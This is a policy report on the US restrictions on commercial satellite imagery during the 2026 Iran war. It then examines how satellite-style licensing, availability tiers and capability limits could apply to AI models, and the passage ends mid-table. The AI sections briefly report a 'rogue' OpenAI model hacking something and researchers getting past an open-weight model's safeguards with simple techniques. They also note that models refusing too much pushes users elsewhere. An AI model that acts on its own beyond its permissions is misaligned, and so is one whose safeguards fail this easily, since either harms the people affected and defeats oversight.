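The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Independent information was scarce. Iran had already blocked most Western media and nearly all communications, and Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress pictures of drone attacks.

Satellite images supplied some of the missing information. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a still-smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Much of the imagery in these early reports came from Planet, whose fleet of more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial fleet.

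Planet then restricted its images of the region in three steps and reopened its archive four months after the first:

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Held new images for four days | The Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9 March | Extended the hold to 14 days | The same area plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region |
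| Early July | Reopened about 250,000 images | The Middle East |

The second date is probably 9 March, though sources disagree. CJR gives 11 March, but CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) quotes a customer note sent on 9 March. The Reuters report in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), published on 11 March, says customers heard on Monday, the 9th.

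Planet presented the first two steps as its own decisions, taken after talking to experts inside and outside government. The third was a response to a government request that all satellite imagery providers "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", according to a Planet email to customers that CJR obtained. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended and would meanwhile release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

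The trade publication SatNews reports that Planet's satellites kept taking images throughout and sending them to the company's databases, where software hid them from customers behind notices that the data was withheld. The company could therefore release the missing months of images later, whereas an order to stop photographing would have left a permanent gap in the record.

### Who received the request

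Planet wrote that the government had asked every provider, but Vantor told Reuters that nobody in the government had contacted it. A spokesperson told CJR, slightly more narrowly, that the company had received no explicit request.

Both companies could be telling the truth. Vantor has restricted images of American bases for years and reserves the right to tighten its controls during a conflict, so officials may have seen no need to ask. They may also have given informal guidance, which a company can follow while still calling the resulting policy its own. American intelligence officials have confirmed that they give companies guidance on sensitive areas, according to MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), which relied on an Israeli television channel's account of a New York Times investigation.

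Vantor's controls worked differently from Planet's. They limited who could order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating, or that an enemy was targeting. The company also kept publishing selected images, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. In a blog post in early March, a Vantor executive wrote that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days of the post, the company had also stopped its occasional releases of Gulf images. Anyone relying on Vantor's free pictures would have seen much more damage from American weapons than from Iranian ones.

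A third company, Satellogic, put Iran on a list of areas where it checks buyers more closely and limits general sales, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. This resembles Germany's screening of individual sales, except that the company writes the list itself.

### After the July reopening

On 4 July, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reported that Planet had restored access to images taken since 9 March, which documented damage to nearly 800 military sites in Iran. The reopening was only partial, although SatNews described it as the end of the restrictions. American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July.

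In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping told customers that they might have encountered "no-go security zones" during the previous six months, where it could not deliver high-resolution images or elevation models. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* placed these zones mainly in the Middle East, with others in parts of Europe and North America, and said they had recently shrunk a great deal. MigNews lists similar blank spots over Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. Apollo also sells images from Vantor and Airbus satellites, so the zones probably did not apply only to Planet's images.

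Planet had only partly restored access by November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). At the end of that month, Euronews reported that the limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use the images to assess harm to civilians.

The US also asked the EU to delay the release of its free Sentinel images, which reporters had been using as a substitute for American ones. The mapping publication Geoawesome dates the request to 26 May. The EU's security committee supported it on 10 June, and the Council of the EU adopted a decision on 13 July. Under the Council's text, the European Commission must take measures covering Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on one specific area. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) places the delay "over the Gulf", but Geoawesome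 reports more precisely that it covers part of the Sea of Oman and lasts 24 hours after the satellite takes an image.

The Europeans took 48 days to agree to a one-day delay on images of one stretch of sea, and they published the decision, its legal basis and its purpose. But Planet's customers learned by email of an indefinite hold on images of several countries, and the American government published no reasons for the hold.

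### The largest customer

Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study conflicts, says companies comply with pressure from Washington because "the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, New York Times opinion video).

Planet and Vantor both have active federal contracts, but the extent of their dependence on this work is harder to establish. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025, faster than the rest of the company. That growth did not necessarily come from the Pentagon, since other governments also buy such services.

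MigNews, again citing the New York Times by way of Israeli television, reports that American defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59 percent of an operator's revenue in some cases. The opinion video gives no percentage. MigNews does not name the company or the year, so the figure is at best an upper limit for the industry, and it would be wrong to apply it to Planet or Vantor in particular.

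A company that gets even a third of its income from one customer has a reason to agree to that customer's requests, even without a threat. But money is not the only explanation for what Planet did. It had imposed the 14-day delay nearly four weeks before it announced the government's request. If an enemy used one of its pictures to help kill American soldiers, Planet would face lawsuits, furious politicians and probably a staff revolt. It might well have kept some delay even if it had no government contracts, though the move from 14 days to an indefinite hold is harder to explain without the request.

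Congress may formalise this influence. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. If the plan puts restrictions into contracts, officials could enforce them by withholding payment or future work. The restrictions would also apply to companies whose licences no longer require them to obey an emergency order.

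### What reporters could not check

The restrictions came too late to hide the war's most notorious strike. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing about 175 people. Planet's images showed a hole in a roof and destroyed buildings in the adjacent military compound. News organisations combined these images with videos of the missile and concluded that the United States was probably responsible. President Trump denied it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists.

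If Planet's 14-day hold had applied from the first day, reporters would have waited until the middle of March for its pictures of the school. Under the indefinite hold, they would have waited until July, unless Planet had made an exception. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told the journalism site Storybench that a delay mostly affects how certain his team can be while events are developing. The team can still use old images to work out where a video was filmed, but it has to qualify what it says about the damage.

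Journalists also told CJR they had dropped stories on weapons, troop positions and damage to American equipment. Bellingcat's Logan Williams had used Planet's frequent pictures to follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and faked their reported positions. Coarser pictures can't always replace sharp ones. In 2023 Ballinger had built a tool that monitored destruction in Gaza using European images alongside detailed American ones. Abdel-Ghani (2026) explains in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that without the detailed images, researchers struggle to identify what kind of building was destroyed and what weapon was used, both of which matter in a war crimes investigation.

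### What they found anyway

The Washington Post's count of damage to American bases is the best example of a workaround. Iranian state-affiliated media had published satellite images of successful strikes. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Post located 128 of these images on the map and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. The reporters also compared them with the most recent detailed images they could get from Planet. They found no sign of fakery, and in a separate search of older Planet images they found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not show.

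The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. The count included radars that warn of incoming attacks.

Iran had an incentive to publish its hits and leave out its misses, so the count is of little use for judging how accurate Iranian missiles were. The count is also probably too low, because the Post had only older or coarser pictures in which to look for damage that Iran had not publicized. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that with recent Planet images his team could have measured the damage more precisely and trusted the pictures fully.

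Others turned to alternative sources. Newsrooms bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or looked on resale sites in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Bellingcat mapped damage with free radar data. Reuters used Sentinel images to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal. A coarse image can show an oil slick that size or a demolished town, but it may not show a single damaged radar dish. The blackout therefore most harmed reporting on small targets, including much of the American equipment that Iran had hit.

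### The case for withholding, and for two weeks

Planet argued that enemies could use its pictures to attack American and allied personnel. A fresh image shows an attacker where to find movable targets, such as parked aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. It also shows whether the last missile hit, so that a commander can decide whether to fire another.

Both uses depend on speed. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, agreed that nobody wants an adversary to use commercial images for targeting, but told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". He saw little reason for the indefinite hold and guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment.

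Lair is mostly right, though some military information stays useful for longer than two weeks. Old pictures can show which hangars an air force prefers. If pictures show that a warning radar is still rubble after a month, Iran knows where there may be a gap in the defences. It can also compare the damage with its records of what it fired, and learn which missiles are accurate. These are reasonable grounds for withholding pictures of particular bases for months.

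These are weak reasons to withhold all images of an entire region. The hold covered Iran itself, where Iranian officers can inspect their own bombed factories in person. Iran could still learn something from American pictures of those sites, such as how its enemies had chosen their targets, but much less than everyone else would. The limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the danger to American troops is hard to see. A formal order would have had to cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, at least on paper, but that rule doesn't apply to a request.

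This evidence doesn't prove the government's motive. An official could want to suppress a picture of a wrecked American radar because it helps Iran or because it embarrasses the Pentagon. A single large zone is also simpler to run than a hundred small ones. Withholding pictures of Iranian towns fits Lair's suspicion better than the official explanation, but he was guessing. So was Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, who told CJR that he also doubted the security rationale. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies that journalists approached declined to comment or did not reply. Nobody in the government has publicly explained why 14 days was too short.

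### Iran's other suppliers

In May CJR reported that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Officials and members of Congress suspected that they had, and Iran could in principle have bought pictures through a middleman. But several news outlets reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China.

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. The Financial Times found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published images of American military activity during the war. Sanctions can make it harder for such companies to do business abroad, but Iran still controls the satellite it acquired. After working with Iran's own pictures, Hill concluded that the country had "actually quite good targeting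 of their own".

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped supplying. The same problem led the Commerce Department to relax its rules in 2020. Withholding images may still have hindered Iran, because no other company matches Planet's daily coverage of the whole region, and an army that loses its best source gets pictures less often even if it has other suppliers. But this benefit depends on Iran having used Planet's images, and there is no public evidence that it did, whereas the harm to reporters and aid groups is well documented.

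American companies may also lose customers over these restrictions. In *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*, Jassem reported in April that users were turning to European and Chinese suppliers, and that the State Department had warned allies in a leaked memo against relying on the Chinese ones. Common Space, a nonprofit that Greer helped found, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups from a country outside American control.

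Gulf governments have also been looking for alternatives. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have imaging satellites. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which entered full operation in June. Kelevitch argues that such countries are swapping one dependence for another, since the Emirati satellites came from a partnership with the Finnish company ICEYE and Pakistan's were launched on Chinese rockets. The war can't have caused all of this, since the Emirates launched its first radar satellite in August 2024 and the Saudi agreement covered much more than images. But a government that was already considering its own satellites now has a better argument for paying for them.

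### Why the government asked

One possible reason for the request is that most licensed American systems may be in Tier 1, to which emergency orders do not apply. A request could go to all operators, including those an order would have left free to sell images.

No one can confirm this from the public record. The Commerce Department has published the foreign systems it uses for comparison, but there appears to be no public list of the American systems in each tier.

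Planet may not fit the explanation. No other company matched its daily coverage, and Commerce considers coverage when it assigns a tier, so at least part of Planet's fleet may belong in Tier 2, where it could be subject to an order. Vantor, which says the government didn't ask it to restrict images, is more likely to be in Tier 1 if the tier depends mainly on sharpness, because Airbus and Chinese companies sell images about as detailed as Vantor's best.

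The limits of the government's power over Tier 1 companies could explain why it sent a request to the whole industry in 2026, but not why it apparently issued no order to the companies it could still bind. A simpler explanation is that an order needs a cabinet secretary's personal approval and could end up in court, while Planet agreed to an indefinite hold over a whole region without either. In 2001, nearly two decades before the tiers existed, the government had full power to give Space Imaging an order and chose to pay the company instead.

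## Who and what an AI licence would cover

A request for restraint, like the one Planet Labs agreed to in 2026, depends on the company's consent. Officials can enforce the conditions of a licence, provided it names someone who can carry them out. For a satellite, NOAA looks for whoever has the final say over what the camera photographs. Control of an AI model can be split among its developer, a separate cloud company that runs it, and millions of users who each decide what it does next.

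As of early December 2026, no American statute required a licence to build or release an AI model. Several bills in Congress would require one.

### From a 2023 proposal to the current bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after release, and that the abilities then spread as others copy, steal or rebuild it. They wanted safety standards first, along with a duty to register and report. They offered licensing as one of several ways to make companies comply, and acknowledged that it could slow innovation and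 favour established firms.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also licenses satellites. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a separate cabinet department.

| Bill | What the government could control | Who would check |
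|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model, which would need approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Use of a model inside or outside the company, which would have to meet federal standards | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, which officials could block, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
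| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development itself, with a complete ban on superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Only the first is plainly a licence to release a model, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Sanders bill goes much further. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would pause advanced development until the new department had set up rules and a review process. The department would then issue permits and could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology improved, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, whereas an American satellite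 company that breaks the terms of its licence risks a fine or the loss of the licence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition may already cover models on sale, depending on how a regulator reads "broad range".

These bills will all lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

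### Developer, training run, model or deployment

Licensing the developer is the simplest option, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 scaled developers' duties to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a large company sells harmless models as well as powerful ones, and a small company may build a dangerous model. NOAA avoids this problem by licensing a company to operate a particular system.

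A licence for each training run would let the government act earliest, before a dangerous model exists. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. However, officials would not know what they were approving. NOAA can calculate a satellite's sharpest possible image from three numbers before launch, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for what a finished model will be able to do.

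A finished model is easier to judge because an inspector can test it, but new versions come out quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was on sale by 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 by 1 September, going by the dates in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Fable 5.2 followed by 11 November. A 60-day review of each version, which is the time Commerce allows itself for a satellite, would have taken up most of the time between releases. The regulator could ask for a new licence only after an important change, as NOAA does. But a little extra training can add a skill or remove a safeguard, so it would be hard to say in advance which changes were minor.

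The last option is to license deployment, meaning the use of a model. The SAFE AI Act would cover even a model that only the developer's own staff use, although most people take deployment to mean public release. Satellite law supports the broader definition because it regulates operating the camera, so a university needs a licence for its satellite even if it never sells a picture. A company could do harm with a model it never sold, or use it to build a stronger one that nobody outside the company knew about.

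The closest match to satellite practice is a licence that the developer holds for a particular model, with conditions on how the company uses the model and supplies it to others. The licence would not cover training, except perhaps to require the developer to give notice of a very large run.

### Who has the final say

NOAA's definition of an operator works well for a hosted model. The developer decides which requests the model will refuse, can retrain it, and can close a customer's account. A cloud company that only supplies the servers resembles the owner of a spacecraft that carries someone else's camera, and would not need a licence. If the cloud company also sells access under its own name and controls the accounts, the regulator would have to read the contract to find out who could cut off a user.

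AI customers choose the tasks, just as satellite customers can tell an imaging company where to point its camera. The imaging company remains the operator because it can refuse. A business that builds a legal research tool on a hosted model is in much the same position as a firm that buys satellite images and counts the ships in them.

The definition stops being useful once a developer publishes a model's weights, because each person who runs a copy then has the final say over what it does. A regulator could hardly license all of them. The developer's last real decision is whether to publish, so the licence would have to cover that decision to have any effect.

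### What an inspector could see

Satellite inspectors have no right to enter commercial data centres that only store images. AI models, however, run in data centres, so a regulator that could not enter them would miss most of what mattered. Wilkins reports that the Sanders bill would give the new department access to all of a developer's digital and physical infrastructure.

An inspector could use that access to check how much computing a training run had consumed, who was able to copy the weights, and what the company did about users it caught misusing the model. The most valuable check would be to test the model with its safeguards switched off, which an outsider with an ordinary account cannot do. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested American closed models this way to compare them with Kimi K3,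 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They explain in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that they disabled the safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

The institutes could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July. The eleven days between the launch and the planned publication of the weights were the last in which any government with power over Moonshot could have imposed an effective condition.

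### A satellite stays one satellite

A company that loses its imaging licence has to stop operating, which ends the supply of images from its satellites. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 550 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is too much for most home computers, but a single server with eight data-centre chips can hold it.

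UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, control who has access, or withdraw the model. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, adds that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust. Revoking the developer's licence after release would punish the company but leave every copy working.

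Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it, so an AI licence would need strict security conditions from the first day for every model whose developer wants to keep it closed. German law requires satellite operators to keep intruders out, regardless of what their competitors sell. American law leaves most security decisions to Tier 1 companies, and an AI licence that copied this rule would have the same gap in a field where it matters more.

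### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the early proposals in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that training costs would keep falling, so a government would have to monitor ever more computers to enforce a licence. They also expected licensing to concentrate the market in a few companies, whose shared flaws would affect everyone who depended on them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published the same year, the programmer Jeremy Howard argued that governments should regulate harmful uses. He feared that limiting powerful models to approved companies would give those companies power over everyone else.

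Narayanan and Kapoor were partly right about feasibility. Open-weight developers now match the best closed models within months, and many of them work outside the United States. But the leading companies are still few, large and easy to find, so a government could license them without searching every computer in the country.

The worry about concentration is harder to answer. Universities hold satellite licences, which suggests that a licence can be cheap enough for small organisations when it has few conditions and a deadline. But if a licence required months of testing and a team of resident inspectors, perhaps only the companies it was meant to restrain could afford it. The burden depends on the threshold, and Congress could exempt small models with one sentence in an AI law.

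Open-weight developers have the most to lose from licensing, since a licence that forbade publishing model weights would put them out of business. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, noted in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### What developers must already do

Existing laws in Europe and two American states require much less than a licence. Each identifies the models of concern by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

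| Law | Models and companies covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
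| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, much the same as California | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer can comply with all three laws without getting approval first. The European law comes closest to a licence. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can then demand access to evaluate the model, and can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the largest developers earn in revenue within a few hours.

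Congress may replace the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state AI rules, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The three Commerce Department bills of December would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

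### An export rule with a floating line

In January 2025, the Commerce Department included an availability test for AI models in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule added a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The control applied to the weights themselves, so a company could still sell foreigners access to a model on its own servers.

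The bureau exempted every model whose weights were freely available, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model, which allowed the threshold "to float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it.

Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer can then freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, even though it exceeds the original threshold. The exemption applies wherever the published model came from, and its reasoning is the same as in NOAA's 2020 satellite rule.

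But the bureau compared models by the computation used to train them, which is only a rough guide to ability. A closed model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations would have stayed under control even if the published model, trained with fewer operations, beat it on every test. The comparison also requires knowing how much computation the published model took, which its publisher may never disclose. Companies could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned its clients that classification could be difficult.

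This was never tested in practice. The licence requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Three models in three tiers

NOAA's test compares what products can do, so an AI version would start by comparing models' capabilities. Public indexes, which combine results from many benchmarks into one score, can be used for a rough trial of such a test.

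Claude Fable 5.1 would be in Tier 1. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka found that it matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. An enemy that Anthropic refused to serve could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, and no American order could stop that.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks like Tier 2. In October it tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Both were ahead of Fable 5.1, which Kimi later matched. If the two indexes rank models in a similar order, only American companies sold models as good as these two, so an order to all of those companies could still have cut off the supply.

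Claude Fable 5.2 is the best candidate for Tier 3. It set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 3 December it had the highest score of any public model on the index that Raschka used, with 368 points compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

That last placement depends on how close a rival must come to count as a substitute. Kimi's score is about 8 percent lower than Fable 5.2's, so Fable 5.2 would immediately go into Tier 1 under the 25 percent margin that NOAA allows between radar satellites. But percentage differences on an AI index aren't comparable to those in radar data. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by eight points on Epoch AI's scale, or under 5 percent. Epoch AI describes an eight-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A regulator would therefore have to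 judge whether customers and attackers would accept one model in place of the other, rather than borrow NOAA's percentage.

A single score also hides large differences between skills. Kimi K3, the July model, was 95 days behind the frontier overall when its weights were released. Yet when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never took full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was a reasonable substitute for frontier models in most office work, but a poor one in serious hacking. Tiers would therefore make more sense for each dangerous ability than for a whole model. Developers can often apply such tiers to a hosted model, for instance by limiting advanced hacking requests to customers they have checked.

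The satellite tiers also assume that the government can order an American supplier to stop. Ergo is the leading American open-weight model, but Amazon published its weights on 1 December and cannot recall them, just as Moonshot cannot recall Kimi's. An AI rule would have to group published models with foreign suppliers' models, whoever made them, because no one within the government's reach can still end the supply.

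Under the satellite rule, a licensee's tier can fall but not rise. This suits AI better than it suits satellites. Published weights stay available even after their developer closes, so there is less reason to move a model back to a higher tier.

### How far behind open models are

The length of a developer's lead determines how long its model would stay out of Tier 1. Raschka measures this lead by taking an open-weight model's score and counting back to the first day that a public closed model reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, while Mozilla compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. UK AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look only at hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

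| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
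| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Some of the spread comes from timing. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open model appears, which is why Kimi's went from 64 days to 93 though the model hadn't changed. The gap between public and private tests is a harder problem for a regulator, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. The shorter lags on public tests may therefore understate how far behind open models are. A government that relied on public scores might release an American company from its conditions months before a real substitute existed.

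Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. It is reasonable to plan for a lag of four months in general ability and six months in hacking, but the next release could come much sooner.

### What a temporary condition could buy

A temporary condition on a Tier 3 satellite can last a year before it needs extending. If a similar condition applied to an AI model and a foreign open-weight model caught up after four months, the condition would lose most of its effect with eight months left. A condition on Fable 5.1 would have had 64 days before that happened, and under the satellite timetable Defense and State could spend 21 days just deciding what to ask for.

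An AI regulator would have to write its conditions before a model's release and lift them as soon as a substitute appeared. Timing is also a problem for new legislation such as the SAFE AI Act, which would allow emergency orders almost immediately but delay most of its other measures by 18 months. By then, open models should have been past the current frontier for about a year.

A few months can still be useful if defenders have a way to use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to selected organisations that protect important software. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, Anthropic described GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company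 Zhipu that anyone could download, as having similarly strong abilities. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its caution as a success and a competitor's release as reckless, but Barry's estimate, published in October, also puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about April.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch had GLM-5.3 study repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Finding the flaws early did provide a head start, but a smaller one than the number of flaws would suggest.

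A condition that lasted only a few months would achieve little against other dangers. Software companies can repair a program in days, but a new vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment can take years. If a model gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, a condition that expired when a foreign model caught up would end long before these defences were ready.

It is also unclear how much a restriction would slow the competitor. If open-weight developers learn mainly by studying the answers of released models, withholding a model from the public also delays them, and the lead lasts longer than the published lags imply. If they advance mostly through their own research, the restriction does not delay their next model. The published lags do not show which is the case, because they are measured from the day a closed model becomes public.

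### When a substitute is no excuse

The availability test assumes that the danger comes from a buyer who could get the same product elsewhere. That is reasonable for satellite images, which do no harm until someone uses them, but an AI agent can cause damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, House members proposed a power to shut down or restrict risky models after what the Washington Examiner called a hack by a rogue OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The availability of an equally capable Chinese model would not have made that incident less harmful. For accidents of this kind, a licence should therefore apply the same conditions to every sufficiently capable model, whether or not a comparable one is available elsewhere.

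Whether a licence condition is worth imposing to prevent deliberate misuse depends on how much it burdens ordinary customers. A limit on the detail of satellite images affected every customer, which gave many of them a reason to buy abroad. A company that hosts an AI model can block a narrow set of requests about pathogens, and most customers will never notice. The company loses few sales, while an attacker has to find another model and the hardware to run it. Some attackers will manage this, but others will give up or make mistakes. When the possible harm is thousands of deaths, stopping even a few attackers is worth a small inconvenience to everyone else.

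Substitutes also differ in how much they help an attacker. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections on. A regulator that removed Claude's safeguards because GLM-5.3's are weak would give attackers a second tool that is easy to misuse, and probably a more convenient one.

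Security researchers ask many of the same questions as hackers, and if American models refuse too much, researchers will move to open-weight models that keep no record of misuse. Banning an American company from selling a capability that anyone can download would hurt the company and protect very few people. Whether to impose restrictions like these should depend on whether the capability is already available elsewhere. An AI licence could still set basic conditions for every model, as satellite licences do even in Tier 1. Developers could be required to report incidents, secure the model's weights and make the model refuse to help with mass-casualty weapons.

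## Limits on AI capability modelled on resolution limits

For years the Commerce Department controlled how much a satellite image could show by limiting one number, its ground sample distance (GSD). The AI counterpart would be a capability limit, which would restrict what a model may do or how strong it may be. Researchers measure AI models in many ways, but no measure yet works as well for setting such a limit as GSD does for cameras.

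### Four tests of a good limit

GSD made a workable limit for four reasons. Officials could calculate it before launch. A sharper picture was usually more useful to an enemy. A company could hardly fake the figure, because the telescope and the orbit determined it. And the government could change the permitted figure without rewriting the rest of the rule. The same four tests give mixed results for the main AI candidates:

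| Measure | Known before release? | Rises with the harm? | Hard to game? | Easy to update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSD | Yes, before launch | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Loosely | Fairly | Yes, but it dates quickly |
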